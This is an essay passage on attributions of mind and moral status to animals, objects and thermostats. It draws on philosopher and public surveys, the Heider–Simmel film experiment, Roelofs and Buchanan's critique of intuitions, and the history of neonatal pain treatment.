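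Living things rank in the same order in all three surveys, but the point at which most people stop attributing consciousness varies more. At the association's meetings, the share of respondents who thought worms were conscious rose from 26 per cent in 2018–19 to 46 per cent in 2025. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers see signs of a trend towards more inclusive views, though respondents in both years chose to take part and the wording changed. The 2025 survey also had no "agnostic" option for this question, which may have led some undecided people to pick an answer.

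The 2020 survey also asked what makes a life go well, and 18.6 per cent of respondents favoured the view that welfare consists in satisfied desires. The case for giving a thermostat moral status draws on this view. About 53 per cent favoured a list of objective goods, such as knowledge and friendship, and it is hard to see how a thermostat could have any of those.

Bourget and Chalmers think it is unclear whether philosophers' views tend to converge on the truth, so they do not offer their figures as a guide to it.

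### Spirits in stones

Philosophers who publish in English and people who attend consciousness conferences are unusual groups. *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2025) draws on surveys of more than 50,000 adults in 36 countries. In 35 of these, interviewers asked whether animals, parts of nature and certain objects "can have spirits or spiritual energies". Across those countries, a median of 62 per cent said yes for animals, 56 per cent for parts of nature such as mountains, rivers or trees, and 28 per cent for objects such as crystals, jewels or stones.

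Countries varied widely around the median. In Greece, 82 per cent of respondents attributed spirits to animals and 12 per cent to objects. In Ghana, 73 per cent attributed them to animals, 87 per cent to parts of nature and 81 per cent to objects such as stones and jewels. If having a spirit meant having a mind, the Ghanaian answers would place objects above animals, the reverse of the philosophers' ranking.

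But believing that an object has a spirit is not the same as believing that it can feel. Someone who thinks a spirit lives in a mountain may believe that quarrying offends the spirit without believing that the mountain feels the drill, just as burgling a house wrongs the people who live there and not the house. Asking about "certain objects" also invites people to think of a blessed crystal or a family jewel, so answering yes does not imply the same belief about gravel. The figures show that many people do not regard stones as mere matter, but not that these people think stones can suffer.

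Traditions that attribute something like a mind to everything may still rank things. In *Panpsychism, intuitions, and the great chain of being*, Roelofs and Buchanan (2018) report that Jains classify beings by their number of senses, from one for the elements, through two for molluscs, up to five for vertebrates. They consider it plausible to read this as a kind of panpsychism, since even the elements have a sense and a soul. Jains and most Western philosophers would agree that a dog has a richer mind than a stone, but disagree about whether the stone has one at all.

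When surveys ask more directly about feeling, people attribute little of it to stones. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025), a review of research on public beliefs, reports that people may attribute slightly more sentience to AI systems than to stones, but in most cases less than to ants. It cites a 2008 study in which people in Australia, China and Italy all placed robots near the bottom of a scale of emotion. Religion seems to matter more when people judge animals. *Experience with animals, religion, and social integration predict anthropomorphism across five countries* found that Buddhists, Hindus and members of smaller religious groups were the most likely to attribute consciousness to animals, and Muslims the least likely.

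### What makes people reluctant to do harm

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) used 2,399 completed online surveys to study how people's views about minds relate to their concern about harm. In each survey, a respondent compared thirteen characters two at a time, 78 pairs in all, on a single question, such as which of the two was more able to feel pain. The characters included a baby, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot.

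The ratings of eighteen mental capacities fell into two groups. Gray and colleagues called one "experience", and it covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and six others. They called the other "agency", and it covered seven capacities, including self-control, memory, planning and thought. Respondents rated God high on agency and low on experience. (Here "experience" is broader than in the philosophers' sense, since it includes pride and having a personality.)

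Respondents also said which of two characters they would find it more painful to harm. Their answers correlated strongly with perceived experience (r = 0.85) and only weakly with perceived agency (r = 0.26). Squaring these figures shows that experience alone could account for about 72 per cent of the variation in the answers, and agency alone for about 7 per cent. The pattern was reversed for judgements about which character deserved more punishment for causing a death, which correlated at 0.22 with experience and 0.82 with agency.

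This helps explain why people are unmoved by a thermostat's goal. If they care about harm mainly to things they think can feel, they will see no harm in thwarting a device that seems to feel nothing, however persistently it pursues 20 °C. It also fits Chalmers's preference for saving one conscious human over five zombies.

The study has limits as evidence about thermostats. None of the characters was a simple device, and the correlations rest on about a dozen characters. People's wish to save a character from destruction correlated with both dimensions, so concern was related to agency too. The researchers also measured which acts people would find painful to commit, not which acts are wrong. A surgeon may find it harder to cut into a child than into an adult, although neither operation is wrong.

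### The triangle that lost its temper

People need little evidence to see a goal. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 female students a film they had made, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They told the students only to write down what happened.

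One student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "He". All the others described living things, mostly people but in two cases birds. In one typical story, two men fight over a girl, she hides in a room, and she escapes with the smaller man while the larger one, in a rage, breaks down the walls. When the researchers told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people, 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or the like. The researchers played the film backwards to a third group of 44, and all but two still saw human actions.

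The students were probably not mistaken. People can tell a story about angry cardboard without believing that cardboard gets angry, and Heider and Simmel themselves used words such as "chases" and "fight" to describe the film because a geometrical description would have been too complicated. McCarthy defended his talk of a thermostat's beliefs partly on similar grounds of convenience. The movements also reflected the real purposes of the people who moved the cardboard between exposures.

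The experiment weakens one argument that a thermostat has a mind. If someone says it is obvious that a thermostat wants the room warm, we can reply that it was just as obvious to these students that a triangle wanted to catch a disc.

### Toasters and a crying friend

Roelofs and Buchanan examine the opposite reaction, our conviction that some things have no mind. They call the usual pattern of judgements the "great chain of being" intuition, after an old European ranking of creatures. Awake adults are at the top, followed by mammals and birds, which most people think are probably conscious. Fish and flies are in the uncertain middle, with trees and bacteria below them. At the bottom are lifeless things such as rocks, raindrops and radiators. People draw the line between conscious and unconscious things in different places, but rarely think something lower down is conscious while something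 higher up is not.

We can deny that rocks are conscious on the grounds that they do not move by themselves, pursue goals or learn. But Roelofs and Buchanan think the usual argument that learning is evidence of consciousness is that the things we consider conscious tend to learn and other things do not. These reasons therefore depend partly on the judgements they are meant to support. They also make the thermostat hard to classify, because it responds to its surroundings in a goal-directed way.

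One defence of the intuition is that it is part of what "conscious" means. Aaronson argued that a definition that made DVD players conscious would be a bad definition, like a theory of heat on which boiling water was colder than ice. Roelofs and Buchanan reply that each of us can fix the meaning of the word from our own case, as having states like these. People often explain the word by saying that rocks are not conscious, but this may only direct attention. If I teach you the word "square" by pointing to the one square you can see on a screen and saying "not there" about the rest, the meaning of the word doesn't imply that there are no other squares.

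Tononi, by contrast, warns against trusting such intuitions at all, since people were once sure that the earth stood still. Roelofs and Buchanan think this goes too far, because the faculty that tells us a rock feels nothing also lets us see at once that a friend who falls over, bleeds and cries is in pain. "People often cry when they are in pain" seems no more certain than "toasters feel nothing", so someone who rejects the second needs a reason to keep the first.

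Roelofs and Buchanan's solution is that the faculty detects only experiences like our own. We recognise pain, fear or attention in another creature because we know them ourselves, and only then conclude that the creature is conscious. We would not notice an experience that had nothing in common with ours. Our judgements that something is conscious are therefore generally reliable, unlike our judgements that something is not. Roelofs and Buchanan say that the claim of reliability covers careful judgements by people who know what makes the thing move, so on their view the students who saw a furious triangle do not refute it.

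If a rock could have an utterly alien experience, its apparent mindlessness would be no evidence against panpsychism, because it would look exactly the same with or without that experience. It would be no evidence for panpsychism either, and the same reasoning would apply to the idea that shadows have alien minds, so panpsychists still need their other arguments.

Buchanan and Roelofs disagree about a version of panpsychism on which we are right to think that rocks and tables lack consciousness and wrong only about particles. One of them accepts it, but both acknowledge a problem. The view relies on our intuition that a conscious thing must be properly unified but rejects our intuition that it must behave intelligently, so its defenders would have to explain why the first intuition is a better guide than the second.

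Kim and Chong (2026), in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, are more optimistic about intuition. They argue that we learn over a lifetime which abilities go with our experiences, and that apparent exceptions such as blindsight may involve faint experience. But their argument concerns each person's own experience and abilities, and nobody has learned in this way whether a thermostat's behaviour goes with any experience.

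The intuition is a better guide to moral status than to consciousness. Roelofs and Buchanan think that moral status depends on particular states, such as pleasure, displeasure and desire. These are familiar to us, so if a rock had them and they affected its behaviour as they affect ours, we should be able to tell. This will not reassure broad sentientists, who think that experiences unlike ours matter too. We can also miss a familiar kind of pain if it has no outward effect, as with the man who wakes each night in agony, unable to move.

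### Babies and magnets

When Andrews and Plumwood reach a deadlock over machines, pointing out that nearly everyone agrees with Andrews is a weak appeal to authority, because nobody in the majority has checked what it is like to be a machine. Similarly, a thousand philosophers who reject conscious particles are not like a thousand independent witnesses, because they have mostly read the same books and each is reasoning from a single example, their own mind.

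Confident majorities have also been wrong about which beings have minds. Descartes denied that animals are conscious, but very few philosophers now deny that cats are. Well into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no pain relief, partly because many doctors believed that babies were too immature to feel pain. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported that premature babies given a strong painkiller during heart surgery had smaller hormonal stress responses and fewer complications than those who were not. In the 2020 survey, 84 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that newborns are conscious.

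People have also made the opposite mistake. According to Aristotle, Thales thought that magnets have souls because they move iron. A list of wrongful exclusions does not show how often exclusions are mistaken, because it leaves out everything that people excluded correctly, which may include every chair and shoe.

The babies' case is also closer to an injured dog's than to a thermostat's. Babies cried and pulled away, and a thermostat does nothing comparable. They would grow into people who could say what hurt. Doctors had discounted the crying and pulling away, and better measurements made that harder to do.
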